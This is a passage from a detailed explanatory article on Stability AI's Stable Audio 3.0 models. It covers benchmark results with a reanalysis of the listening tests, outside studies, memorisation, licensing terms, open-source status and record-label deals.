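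Because the recordings are under copyright, Cai did not release the adapter, and did not test whether it reproduces parts of them. Stability AI's claim of licensed training data covers only the original models, since whoever trains a LoRA chooses the data for it.

The developer thepatch, who often transforms and extends guitar recordings, trained an adapter for SAME-L's decoder to reduce the squeaks. After three extra rounds of encoding and decoding, the adapter cuts the number of squeak-like moments by 89 per cent. It leaves the latents unchanged, so it works alongside LoRAs for the transformer. An earlier version added a faint hum at 172 Hz, because SAME produces sound in patches of 256 samples and the adapter repeated the same small error in each one. An extra training loss removed the hum. A live music tool has used the adapter since August 2026, but the adapter needs a modified copy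 of Stability AI's code.

maxgraf repackaged Small and Medium for *SA3 Variations*, a Windows application that musicians can install without creating an account to download the weights. In research, *AutoSynth* uses audio from Stable Audio 3.0 as a step between a text prompt and a synthesizer program, whose settings a musician can then edit. It also tried SAME's encoders as a replacement for its own, but they did worse and made training unstable.

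Two weeks after the release, the download page for Medium listed only one adapter. That count is old and includes only adapters that their creators had uploaded and linked to the model, so it is a poor measure of private use.

### What the models can't edit

The mask selects stretches of time, so an edit replaces every sound within them. A musician can replace ten seconds of the house track, but to replace the bass in those ten seconds and keep the drums, they would first have to separate the instruments with other software.

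The models also don't accept editing instructions such as "remove the drums" or "make the guitar louder". Instead, a prompt describes the audio that should result. Evans and colleagues left out instruction-based editing because it usually requires training data with separate recordings of each instrument. They also excluded lyrics, so users can't write words for a track or change the words of an existing song.

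The models also lack controls that vary over time, such as a volume curve or a hummed melody to follow. Evans and colleagues suggest that developers could add them by fine-tuning the released models.

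## How the models scored against others

Evans and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results for Stable Audio 3.0 in instrumental music and sound effects. They compared it with open-weight models from other developers and with Stability AI's earlier models, using automatic scores and a listening test with 14 participants.

The music prompts were 424 captions from the Song Describer Dataset. Evans and colleagues had removed captions that were incoherent or ambiguous, or that mentioned vocals, speech or sound effects. The sound-effect prompts came from the BBC's library. Evans and colleagues avoided AudioCaps, another collection of captioned sounds, because its recordings cover only part of the audible frequency range.

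### Music against song generators and version 2.5

The music tests compared Stable Audio 3.0 with two outside open-weight models that generate full songs, ACE-Step 1.5 and DiffRhythm 2. ACE-Step uses a language model to plan the piece and a diffusion model to produce the sound. The results below are for two-minute tracks, with the spread of the listeners' ratings after each average.

| Model | FAD | CLAP score | Quality | Relevance | Musicality | Time on an H200 |
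|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRhythm 2 | 0.293 | 0.158 | 3.05 ± 0.94 | 2.10 ± 1.29 | 2.60 ± 1.10 | 3.88 s |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 0.193 | 0.321 | 3.35 ± 1.09 | 3.30 ± 1.13 | 3.15 ± 1.31 | 6.23 s |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | 0.106 | 0.395 | 3.90 ± 0.79 | 4.30 ± 0.66 | 3.70 ± 0.92 | 0.85 s |
| Small | 0.145 | 0.393 | 3.20 ± 0.89 | 3.60 ± 0.94 | 3.15 ± 0.81 | 0.45 s |
| Medium | 0.107 | 0.390 | 4.20 ± 0.89 | 4.25 ± 0.85 | 4.15 ± 0.93 | 0.78 s |
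| Large | 0.101 | 0.393 | 3.95 ± 0.89 | 3.80 ± 1.11 | 4.30 ± 0.73 | 0.81 s |

Medium and Large beat both outside models, DiffRhythm 2 and ACE-Step, on every measure. They also run about five times faster than DiffRhythm 2 and eight times faster than ACE-Step. Small runs on a laptop, yet it has the same musicality score as ACE-Step and similar scores for quality and relevance.

The comparison with version 2.5 is much closer. The automatic scores are nearly the same, and listeners gave version 2.5 the highest score for relevance. The new models improved most in musicality, where Medium averaged 4.15 and Large 4.30, compared with 3.70 for version 2.5.

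At 190 seconds, the longest that version 2.5 can manage, there was no listening test.

| Model | FAD | CLAP score | Time on an H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRhythm 2 | 0.307 | 0.088 | 5.85 s |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 0.184 | 0.273 | 9.21 s |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | 0.128 | 0.375 | 0.85 s |
| Medium | 0.116 | 0.362 | 0.88 s |
| Large | 0.100 | 0.373 | 0.93 s |

Both new models have a better FAD than version 2.5 here, and Large's is better by a fair amount, but version 2.5 has the highest CLAP score. Evans and colleagues give no margins of error for the automatic scores.

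### Which differences the listening test can separate

Evans and colleagues don't say how many clips each person rated. But every average is a multiple of 0.05, as it would be if each model received 20 whole-number ratings, and the spreads are consistent with standard deviations of 20 ratings. If that is the number, each model received fewer than two ratings per participant.

The uncertainty in the difference between two averages, its standard error, depends on both standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the number of ratings $n$:

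$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}} .$$

The standard error of the difference in musicality scores between Large and version 2.5 is $\sqrt{(0.73^2 + 0.92^2)/20} \approx 0.26$. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the difference. If the interval includes zero, the test hasn't shown which model is better.

| Comparison | Measure | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
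|---|---|---|---|
| Medium minus ACE-Step 1.5 | Musicality | +1.00 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| Large minus version 2.5 | Musicality | +0.60 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| Medium minus version 2.5 | Musicality | +0.45 | −0.1 to 1.0 |
| Large minus version 2.5 | Relevance | −0.50 | −1.1 to 0.1 |
| Large minus Medium | Musicality | +0.15 | −0.4 to 0.7 |
| Large minus Medium | Quality | −0.25 | −0.8 to 0.3 |
| Large minus Medium | Relevance | −0.45 | −1.1 to 0.2 |

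Medium clearly leads ACE-Step, by similar margins in quality and relevance. The interval for Large's lead over version 2.5 in musicality only just excludes zero. That lead is one of six comparisons between the two larger models and version 2.5, and the chance that at least one would look this convincing by luck is up to one in four. Medium also scored higher than version 2.5 in musicality, so the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

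These intervals treat all the ratings as independent, though the same people probably rated several models. An analysis of the individual ratings could distinguish more of the differences from chance, but Evans and colleagues publish only averages and spreads.

The test doesn't show that Large, the closed model, sounds better than Medium, which users can download. Medium averaged higher for quality and relevance and Large for musicality, but all three differences could easily be due to chance. Large does have slightly better FAD and CLAP scores at both lengths.

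### Sound effects of up to five seconds

The main test of sound effects used the 393 BBC recordings that last five seconds or less, because the Woosh models can't generate anything longer. Woosh DFlow is a faster, distilled version of Woosh Flow. TangoFlux, another open-weight model, can generate up to 30 seconds of audio.

| Model | FAD | CLAP score | Quality | Relevance | Time on an H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
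| TangoFlux | 0.760 | 0.179 | 2.35 ± 1.04 | 3.25 ± 1.37 | 1.90 s |
| Woosh DFlow | 0.619 | 0.228 | 3.10 ± 1.25 | 3.20 ± 1.64 | 0.06 s |
| Woosh Flow | 0.580 | 0.277 | 3.45 ± 1.19 | 3.80 ± 1.28 | 1.92 s |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.501 | 0.263 | 2.95 ± 1.32 | 3.30 ± 1.30 | 12.30 s |
| Stable Audio Open Small | 0.500 | 0.277 | 3.10 ± 1.12 | 3.55 ± 1.00 | 0.24 s |
| Small SFX | 0.395 | 0.351 | 3.35 ± 1.39 | 3.25 ± 1.45 | 0.41 s |
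| Medium | 0.369 | 0.369 | 3.65 ± 1.14 | 3.95 ± 1.23 | 0.60 s |
| Large | 0.358 | 0.370 | 3.60 ± 0.94 | 3.85 ± 1.04 | 0.64 s |

Stability AI's models outperform all the others on the automatic scores, but the listener ratings don't support Evans and colleagues' claim that they do so consistently. Listeners preferred Woosh Flow to Small SFX on both questions and rated the older Stable Audio Open Small as more relevant than Small SFX. Medium and Large have the highest averages, but they lead Woosh Flow by only 0.05 to 0.20 points, and it would take a gap of about 0.7 to rule out chance.

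By the same calculation as for music, the new models clearly beat only one outside or older model in listener ratings, TangoFlux, and only on quality. The evidence that they are "state of the art" in sound effects therefore comes mostly from automatic metrics. Woosh Flow's narrow frequency range worsens its FAD score, which is fair if a sound designer needs the high frequencies, but listeners didn't seem to mind much.

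### How the design affects the comparison

Evans and colleagues gave ACE-Step and DiffRhythm 2 only instrumental prompts to make the comparison fair to Stable Audio 3.0, which can't generate singing. They labeled the prompts as instrumental for ACE-Step and turned on its planning stage, so it had a reasonable chance of doing well. They gave DiffRhythm 2 the prompt as a style description and turned lyrics off. Its relevance score of 2.10 suggests that it barely followed the prompts in that mode, so outscoring it is only weak evidence of Stable Audio 3.0's quality.

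Evans and colleagues left out three other song generators. JAM needs lyrics and a reference recording, while YuE and HeartMuLa work from lists of tags and focus on vocal music. The comparison also includes no outside model made specifically for instrumental music. MusicGen would have been an obvious choice, and they don't explain its absence.

The prompts for Stability AI's models, including version 2.5, all began with the recommended "TrackType" labels. This is reasonable for measuring what each system can do when used properly, but a user who types only a description should expect somewhat worse results than the published ones.

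Evans and colleagues don't discuss how the CLAP loss used in training affected the CLAP scores. It probably widened the lead over ACE-Step, but the base version of Medium, trained without that loss, was already ahead on two-minute music, scoring 0.352 to ACE-Step's 0.321.

Even an untainted CLAP score only weakly predicts what people prefer. In *Text-to-music Generation via Structured Captions and Interpretable Evaluation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 128 listeners which of two clips better matched a prompt, using 600 clips from three other music generators. The rank correlation between CLAP scores and people's choices was 0.165 for these listeners and 0.211 for 13 professional musicians. A method that broke each prompt into separate yes-or-no questions reached 0.421 for the listeners and 0.414 for the musicians. Differences of a few thousandths in CLAP score between Stability AI's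 own models are therefore not worth much attention.

Evans and colleagues compared their models with what they describe as the most competitive open ones, but left out Suno and other commercial song generators without saying why. "State of the art" can therefore only mean the best among open-weight models and Stability AI's own. Public rankings based on listeners' votes, such as Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, do include commercial systems. That leaderboard puts Mureka V9 first with 1,177 points and Suno V5.5 second with 1,171, a difference well within the margin of error. None of its top thirteen models is from Stability AI.

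### A comparison with commercial systems

*TTM-Bench* (Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues, 2026) is the best available comparison of Stable Audio 3.0 with another company's commercial models. It covers 13 systems, including Google's Lyria 2 and Lyria 3, but not Suno. The researchers used Stable Audio 3.0 through its API and don't say which size it was.

The researchers extracted the genre, tempo and other properties of 100 commercially released tracks. From these, a language model wrote ten prompts for each track and system, in whatever format the system accepts, and the researchers kept the five that best matched the original track by CLAP score. Each system then made four 30-second clips per prompt, 26,000 in total across all systems. The researchers removed any vocals before scoring the clips.

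The overall score measures how well a clip matches the intended music. It gives 40 per cent of the weight to CLAP similarity, 35 per cent to genre, and 25 per cent to tempo and tone colour.

| System | CLAP similarity | Genre | Tempo and tone | Overall | Waiting time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio 2.5 | 0.476 | 0.676 | 0.829 | 0.634 | 5.6 s | $0.20 |
| Lyria 3 | 0.460 | 0.665 | 0.868 | 0.634 | 11.6 s | $0.04 |
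| Stable Audio 3.0 | 0.476 | 0.662 | 0.834 | 0.631 | 9.8 s | $0.26 |
| Lyria 2 | 0.380 | 0.647 | 0.827 | 0.585 | 36.4 s | $0.10 |
| MusicGen Large | 0.288 | 0.645 | 0.802 | 0.541 | 23.7 s | – |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.365 | 0.536 | 0.823 | 0.539 | 62.0 s | – |

Stable Audio 3.0, version 2.5 and Lyria 3 scored almost the same. The interval Adorni and colleagues calculated for the difference between Lyria 3 and Stable Audio 3.0 includes zero. The similar scores for versions 2.5 and 3.0 agree with Stability AI's own finding that the new models follow prompts about as well as version 2.5. The score doesn't test the claimed gain in musicality, because it doesn't measure melody, harmony or sound quality, and no people listened to the clips.

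The waiting times for the commercial systems include network delay and any time in a queue. An API customer therefore waited almost ten seconds for 30 seconds of music, although the model itself can make two minutes in under one second on an H200. Stable Audio 3.0 was also slower and more expensive than version 2.5.

### Keys and time signatures

An average relevance score can hide serious failures on particular requests. In *Beyond Prompted Agreement*, Wang (2026) gave Medium, ACE-Step 1.5 and another song generator, LeVo2, sets of three prompts that differed only in one musical instruction. One prompt omitted the instruction, and the other two contained different versions of it. Software then detected the key or the number of beats per bar in each 30-second clip.

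Medium produced the exact target key in 67.4 per cent of clips when the prompt named it, compared with 2.9 per cent when the prompt named no key. The rate was 66.7 per cent for ACE-Step and 5.5 per cent for LeVo2. The key detector agrees with a clear majority of experts about 80 per cent of the time, so the true rates may be different.

When the prompt didn't include a time signature, 96.9 per cent of Medium's clips had four beats to the bar, as most popular music does. Strangely, the share fell to 56.3 per cent when Wang added "4/4 time signature" to the prompt. Adding "3/4 time signature" raised the share of clips with three beats to the bar from 1.6 to 48.4 per cent.

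A likely explanation is that people rarely mention a time signature unless it is unusual, so Medium may have learned to associate the words "time signature" with music that isn't in four. Wang doesn't test this, but the results with other wordings are consistent with it. When the prompts said "four beats per bar" or "The music has four beats in each bar", more than 80 per cent of clips had four beats. But when the prompts asked for three beats in the same ways, none of the clips had three.

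The exact percentages could change, because the beat detector agreed with experts about 75 per cent of the time and the example prompts lack Stability AI's recommended labels. But a 40-point drop is too large to dismiss. For an ordinary house track, it is better to leave "4/4" out of the prompt.

### Medium and Small as baselines

Researchers have also compared their own systems with the open models. In *MusicLayout* (2026), a team from Zhejiang University and other institutions compared Medium with MusicGen and two versions of ACE-Step on three sets of prompts. Medium had the highest CLAP score on all three, at 0.378, 0.352 and 0.365, while the better ACE-Step version scored 0.300, 0.313 and 0.317. These scores support Stability AI's result on different prompts, although the CLAP training affects them too.

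Medium had a better FAD than both versions of ACE-Step on only one set. Two of the sets use music synthesised from MIDI files, which are lists of notes, so a good FAD on those sets partly means that the model's output sounds like a software instrument.

The team's more useful test measured structure, which Stability AI's own tests didn't. The score, from 0 to 1, is based on whether changes between sections came within three seconds of those in the original piece. Medium scored 0.809, 0.812 and 0.794, slightly below the standard ACE-Step 1.5 (0.831, 0.828 and 0.797) and above MusicGen (0.757, 0.746 and 0.756). Prompts usually don't include the timing of section changes, so a good piece could score badly. Still, there is no sign that Medium organises long pieces better than ACE-Step. The team's listening test didn't include Medium.

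In *MusicFlux*, Baoueb, Marques and colleagues (2026) compared their model, which has about 860 million parameters, with the base version of Small. On instrumental prompts from the Song Describer Dataset, Small did better on both measures. It scored 0.559 for matching the prompt, against 0.521 for the better version of MusicFlux, and its output was closer to real music.

MusicFlux beat Small at filling in missing passages. An audio-language model rated, from 0 to 1, how well each new passage fitted the recording. Small scored 0.825 and MusicFlux 0.843. The original recordings scored only 0.883, so the gap is modest but meaningful. Baoueb and colleagues chose Small because it was the closest in size. They didn't test the post-trained version that most people use, or Medium, which edits much better than Small in Stability AI's tests.

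*A Quantized Native Runtime for On-Device Semantic Audio Generation* (2026), a paper by another group, reports a speed test on a consumer graphics card, which the technical report lacks. Using Stability AI's software on an RTX 3070 with 8 GB of memory, Medium made a ten-second clip in 0.44 seconds, or 22 seconds including the time to start the program and load the model. The group's own software, aria, reduced that total to 2.9 seconds and cut peak memory from 5.9 to 4.2 GB. It could also run Medium without a graphics card, in 9.8 seconds.

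### Memorisation and musicians' opinions

No published study appears to have measured how often Stable Audio 3.0 reproduces its training recordings. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that developers can measure this but seldom do, with the song generator YuE as an exception. Evans and colleagues report no such test. Earlier research on audio diffusion models found more memorisation with smaller training sets, which suggests that the risk is lower for the Stable Audio 3.0 family, trained on 1.3 million recordings, than for a LoRA trained on a few hundred.

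The closest work, *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (2026), describes a way to judge from a model's output whether a track was in its training data. It tests the method on the older Stable Audio Open and two other models. A track can leave traces in the output without the model ever copying it, so the method doesn't directly measure memorisation. Researchers could try it on Medium, using Stability AI's list of Freesound recordings as known examples.

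Detailed reviews by named musicians are also hard to find. The most specific criticism comes from an unsigned article published six days after the release, Dubspot's *Stable Audio 3 Is Stability AI's Most Useful Audio Release Yet* (2026). It praises the ambient drones, sound effects and loops but finds the song structure weaker than that of competing products. It also complains that changing only the seed, the number that determines the starting noise, often produces nearly identical melodies.

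Dubspot attributes these opinions to "working producers" without naming any or describing a test. The article also says that Medium runs in a few seconds on a MacBook Pro M4, a machine on which Evans and colleagues timed only Small, so at least some of the article may not come from direct experience. The complaint about melodies is still worth testing, because the published scores don't measure how much tracks from the same prompt vary. A researcher could generate a few dozen tracks from one prompt with different seeds and compare their melodies.

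## What was released on 20 May 2026 and under what licence

Stability AI put Small and Medium on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which let outside researchers test them. The release also included most of what a developer needs to adapt the two models.

| Part of Stable Audio 3.0 | Public download? | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Small SFX, Small and Medium, post-trained | Yes | Hugging Face |
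| Base models of all three | Yes | Hugging Face, "Extra Models" collection |
| SAME-S and SAME-L | Yes | Same collection |
| Code for generating audio and training LoRAs | Yes | GitHub, stable-audio-3 |
| Code for research and full training | Yes | GitHub, stable-audio-tools |
| Large | No | Online service or enterprise contract |
| Training audio | No | Freesound hosts its share; AudioSparx's is under a private agreement |

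Other developers can therefore train the same design on their own audio, but they can't reproduce Medium without AudioSparx's recordings.

The licence for the code is not entirely clear. The metadata for the stable-audio-3 repository lists the MIT License, which allows almost any use, but the README by Evans and colleagues refers users to the Community License. Most likely MIT covers the code and the Community License covers the weights, though the README doesn't state this.

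### Getting Large, and getting past the sign-up page

Customers can use Large through Stability AI's API or, with an enterprise contract, run it on their own machines. Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks* says Large is also available through fal. For people who don't want to run Medium themselves, fal sells access to it at $0.0376 per track, about a seventh of the $0.26 that Adorni and colleagues list for an unspecified model size through Stability AI's API.

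Downloading Medium requires a Hugging Face account. Users must also share their contact details and accept the Community License, Stability AI's privacy policy and Google's terms for the text encoder.

People can get the weights without going through this gate, because the Community License allows redistribution. For example, maxgraf's repackaged copies of Small and Medium need no account. The T5ynth project also hosted an identical, ungated copy of the older Stable Audio Open Small, citing the licence as its permission. The licence still binds people who get the weights this way, since using the model counts as accepting it.

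### Who can use the models for free

The general text of the Community License (Stability AI, 2024) dates from 5 July 2024, almost two years before Stable Audio 3.0. It applies to a list of models that the company maintains separately. An early version of that list, *Core Models* (Stability AI, 2025), lists only one audio model, Stable Audio Open 1.0. Stability AI's licensing page, *Select a license*, now also names Stable Audio 3.0.

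The licence grants separate rights for commercial use and for research and non-commercial use, which includes hobby projects and "evaluation and testing". Commercial use covers selling a product, running an online service and using the models inside a business. Commercial users must register with Stability AI, but they pay nothing unless their annual revenue exceeds $1 million.

All revenue counts towards that limit, even if none of it comes from AI. So does the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies linked by more than 50 per cent of the voting rights. A five-person studio that belongs to a large publisher is therefore over the limit. One-off sales also count, although Music Business Worldwide describes the threshold as annual recurring revenue, a term that usually refers to subscriptions.

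The Community License and Stability AI's explanation of it differ in two places. The licence ends "any licenses granted" once a user's revenue passes $1 million, which taken literally includes the right to do research. The company's licensing page exempts research-only use whatever the organisation's revenue, and most universities depend on that exemption because they are far above the limit. The page also lists API providers among the customers for the enterprise licence, whereas the Community License expressly allows smaller companies to offer the models through an API. A small hosting company would therefore be wise to check with Stability AI first.

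### Tracks, fine-tuned models and rival models

Stability AI told users in its announcement, "You own your outputs". The clause behind this settles ownership only between the user and the company, and only as far as the law permits. Stability AI gives up any claim to a track, but it can't give the user a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be the author of the result. Someone who typed a prompt and sold the track might therefore be unable to stop others from copying it. A musician who rearranged the track or played over it would have a better claim, at least to those contributions.

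Users also own the models they derive from Stable Audio 3.0, subject to Stability AI's ownership of the original. Under the licence, these derivative works include LoRAs, other fine-tuned versions and any model trained on the model's output. Anyone who distributes the original weights, a derivative work or a product that uses either must include a copy of the licence and a notice file, and prominently display "Powered by Stability AI". A generated track isn't a derivative work, so a musician can apparently release one without the credit.

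The most important restriction for AI developers is a ban on using the models or their output to create or improve another "foundational generative AI model". The licence doesn't define the term, but Stability AI explains on its licensing page that it covers new architectures and not LoRAs, fine-tuned versions or even models retrained from scratch.

This limits the value of the public autoencoder. A company would probably break the licence if it trained its own new kind of music generator on SAME-L's latents, or on a million tracks generated with Medium, even if it owned all those tracks. The ban doesn't clearly apply to someone who buys a track, though, because the licence doesn't require sellers to impose it on buyers.

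### How the licence can end

Stability AI can terminate the licence if a user breaks any of its terms. The licence ends automatically if the user's revenue passes the limit, or if the user sues the company claiming that the models or their output infringe the user's rights. A Freesound contributor who uses the Small model would therefore lose the licence by suing over the model's training.

After termination, users must delete the models and anything derived from them, including their LoRAs, but they don't have to delete tracks. The licence doesn't list the ownership clause among those that survive termination. Ownership already acquired wouldn't normally lapse, but clearer drafting would have removed the doubt.

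### The acceptable use policy and Google's terms

The Community License also incorporates Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which applies even to people who run the weights on their own computers. Most of its bans, such as those on sexual content and facial recognition databases, have little to do with instrumental music. Three rules could affect musicians: users must be at least 18, they can't impersonate others without consent, and they can't mislead people by pretending that a human made the output.

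Stability AI can revise its acceptable use policy after someone has downloaded a model, because the licence refers to the policy as updated from time to time. ConductAtlas' *Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy*, a page that tracks changes to company terms, records a version dated 30 September 2026 that still requires disclosure of AI-generated content.

T5Gemma, the text encoder, is licensed separately under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which set no revenue limit. Google claims no rights to the output but prohibits certain uses. Anyone who distributes T5Gemma must include those prohibitions in their own agreement with users, supply a copy of Google's terms and add a notice file. Offering the encoder through an online service also counts as distribution but doesn't require the notice file.

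Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. It's hard to see how Google could do this to a copy on a disconnected laptop. The right could still matter to a company whose product depends on the T5Gemma encoder, because termination would require the company to delete it. An enterprise licence from Stability AI doesn't by itself remove Google's conditions.

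### What the enterprise licence adds

The enterprise licence lets companies above the revenue limit use the models commercially. Stability AI also lists implementation help, with custom model training and consulting available as upgrades. It sets the price for each customer individually.

The most valuable addition may be indemnification, a promise to cover certain legal costs. If a record label sued a games company because a track from Medium copied one of its recordings, Stability AI would be responsible for the costs its contract covers. Stability AI promises indemnification under the enterprise licence in its announcement and on its product page, *Stable Audio 3.0*, but doesn't list it among the benefits on the licensing page. The announcement doesn't specify a cap or whether indemnification covers tracks made with a customer's own LoRA, so a buyer would need to check both in the contract.

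Free users get no such protection. The Community License supplies the models and their output "as is", with no warranty that they don't infringe anyone's rights. If a user breaks the licence and a third party makes a claim as a result, the user must indemnify Stability AI.

These terms are hard to reconcile with the technical report, in which Evans and colleagues write that the training data lets artists and developers use Stable Audio 3.0 "without legal concerns". Licensed training data probably lowers the risk of a legal claim but doesn't remove it, and under the free licence the user bears the remaining risk.

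### Three cases

**A hobbyist who sells a track** made with Medium should register as a commercial user, which is free. Making music for fun is non-commercial. In LordAnuar's *Can the music I created be used commercially?*, a discussion on Medium's download page, the reply is that users own their output and can use it commercially if they follow the Community License and Google's terms. The hobbyist doesn't have to credit Stability AI on the track, but can't market it as a hand-played recording. If the track turned out to copy a training recording, the hobbyist would have to deal with the claim alone.

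A game studio with $3 million in revenue needs an enterprise licence to make footsteps or menu music with Medium, even if the game earns nothing. Using the model for an internal prototype also counts as commercial. The studio can probably evaluate Medium for free first, because testing is non-commercial under the licence and Stability AI's published answers state that large organisations pay only for commercial use. Stability AI can refuse to sell the studio a licence, though it says turning customers away is contrary to its goals.

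The studio could instead hire a freelance composer who earns less than $1 million and uses Medium, then buy the finished tracks. Nothing in the Community License appears to prevent this, because the composer owns the output. The studio would save the licence fee but have no indemnity from Stability AI.

If the studio had started below the $1 million limit and later crossed it, it would have to either buy a licence or stop using Medium and delete its LoRAs. It could keep the sounds already in its games.

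The Secret Laboratory's *Grainstorm AI Models* is an example of a developer offering Small in an app. The app, Grainstorm, is a sampler, an instrument that builds new sounds from recordings. It can download compressed copies of Small and Small SFX to run on the user's device. The download page displays the required credit and copyright notice and explains the revenue limit. It doesn't mention Google's terms, which the developer would also have to pass on if the download or the app includes T5Gemma.

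The licence is less clear about what the app's users can do. Its section on commercial use doesn't apply to people who receive the model as part of an "integrated end user product", probably to spare them from registering or checking their revenue. But the same section grants the permission for commercial use, so read literally, the exemption removes that permission too. A developer whose customers sell their music should ask Stability AI to confirm that this is allowed.

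A developer can't put Small in a music app for schoolchildren, because the acceptable use policy requires users to be adults.

### Open weights are not open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that anyone be able to use such software for any purpose, including business. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI applies the same principle to models. It also requires public weights and code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer can withhold the data itself if the law prevents sharing it.

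AudioSparx's private recordings therefore don't automatically disqualify Stable Audio 3.0, although the published description of them may not be detailed enough. The Community License does disqualify it, because the revenue limit excludes some users and the ban on building foundational models excludes some purposes. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, categorises the Community License as "Proprietary Free".

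The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses models on 14 criteria covering data, weights, code, documentation and licensing, takes the same view of the licence in its entry for the older Stable Audio Open and also notes the login requirement. Stable Audio 3.0 has the same kind of licence and a similar requirement, so it would probably face the same objections.

*Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*, a post on Hugging Face, argues that a company can't claim open-source principles while restricting commercial use by larger businesses. The objection is correct under the Open Source Initiative's definition. The Stable Audio 3.0 announcement avoids the problem by calling the models "open-weight", but the company description at the bottom of the same page still refers to "open-source generative AI".

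### Do other open models carry more risk?

In the announcement, Stability AI claims that, to its knowledge, other open music models "either restrict commercial use or carry the risks" of training on unlicensed music. The model cards for MusicGen and ACE-Step 1.5 differ on these points.

| Model | Licence for the weights | Free commercial use | Training data, according to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
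| Stable Audio 3.0 (Small SFX, Small, Medium) | Community License | Up to $1 million in revenue | AudioSparx and Freesound |
| MusicGen | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No | Licensed music from Meta's own collection, Shutterstock and Pond5 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | MIT | Yes, at any revenue | Licensed, royalty-free and synthetic music |

MusicGen fits the claim. Meta trained it on licensed music, but its licence rules out commercial use for everyone, including the hobbyist.

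ACE-Step 1.5 is a counterexample if its developers' account is accurate. The game studio could use it commercially without paying, which it can't do with Medium. But ACE-Step's model card describes the training data only by category and doesn't name suppliers. Outsiders can check more of Stability AI's account because it includes a list of Freesound recordings. They still can't inspect the AudioSparx agreement, and a musician has sued both companies over recordings in that library.

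The claim also leaves out the Community License's limit on commercial use. A business with less than $1 million in revenue can use Medium commercially for free, and has unusually specific information about the model's training data. A larger business must either pay Stability AI, and possibly receive indemnification, or use ACE-Step for free with less detailed information about its training data.

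## The record companies and Stability AI

The three largest record companies, Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group, all own shares in Stability AI, but the company's list of training audio for Stable Audio 3.0 includes none of their catalogues. In late 2025, Universal and Warner agreed to develop tools with Stability AI, and all three record companies invested in August 2026.

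### The agreements of late 2025

Universal and Stability AI announced a "strategic alliance" on 30 October 2025. In a joint statement published by Stability AI (2025), they promised professional tools for artists, producers and songwriters. Stability AI's researchers would study what Universal's artists needed and work with them to explore new ways of recording and composing. The companies described the tools as "fully licensed" and "commercially safe" but didn't specify whose recordings would train the models. Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, said Universal would consider only products based on responsibly trained models.

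Warner's agreement followed on 19 November. In the joint statement, also published by Stability AI (2025), the two companies promised protection for creators' rights, new sources of revenue, and professional tools that use "ethically trained models". Carletta Higginson, Warner's chief digital officer, said they were laying the groundwork for an ethical music ecosystem. Neither statement includes a release date or terms for paying artists.

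In the same weeks, the record companies signed very different deals with other AI companies. Universal settled its copyright lawsuit against Udio, a song generator, the day before it announced the alliance with Stability AI. Its lawsuit against Suno, another song generator, continued, according to the law firm Manatt's *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. The Decoder reported that under the Udio deal, Universal's artists would be paid both when their songs were used for training and when subscribers made new works from them.

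Warner settled with Udio on the day it announced its work with Stability AI. Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025) reports that the settlement covered Warner's recordings and its music publishing business. A day later, all three record companies and their publishing arms announced licences with the startup Klay Vision, according to North State Journal's *Sony, Warner, Universal sign AI music licensing deals with startup Klay* (2025). The licences let Klay train generative models on the companies' music, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup*.

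### Whether the labels licensed their catalogues

Press reports disagree about what Stability AI received. A post on the IPKat legal blog, *Copyright's witching hour strikes*, calls Universal's alliance a licensing agreement. Dina (2026), in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model*, describes it as an alliance to develop AI music tools.

The companies' own descriptions are better evidence.

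| AI company | Record companies and dates | Type of deal | Training licence announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udio | Universal (October 2025), Warner (November 2025) | Settlement and licence | Yes |
| Klay | Universal, Sony, Warner (November 2025) | Licence | Yes |
| Suno | Warner (November 2025), BMG (August 2026), Believe (September 2026) | Settlement and licence with Warner; licences with the others | Yes |
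| Stability AI | Universal (October 2025), Warner (November 2025) | Joint development of tools | No |
| Stability AI | Universal, Sony, Warner (August 2026) | Investment | No |

Universal and Warner announced their other training licences, so they had little reason to hide one with Stability AI. Most likely, they had agreed to develop tools together and left the question of licensing their catalogues for later.

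However, a later statement hints at a licence. In September 2026, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff in a note that he expected partners including Stability AI to launch services on which fans could remix music they already love. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026) quotes the note. A remix service would need a licence for the music. But Kyncl named Spotify, Udio, Klay and Stability AI in one sentence, and Stability AI's announced plans are for professional tools, so his statement is weak evidence of a signed agreement.

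No public statement by the companies shows that Universal, Warner or Sony had licensed a catalogue to Stability AI for training. An unpublished licence is possible, but it would not have affected Stable Audio 3.0, because Stability AI had all of the model's training audio more than a year before the first alliance.

Such a licence would also be hard to combine with open weights. Universal favours what the Los Angeles Times' *Why some musicians aren't happy about labels signing AI deals with platforms* (2026) calls a "walled garden", in which users can't download the songs they make or distribute them elsewhere. Udio works this way. A user who has downloaded Medium can run it offline and keep every track, so Universal would have no such control over songs made with a version trained on its catalogue.

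### From the May release to the August investment

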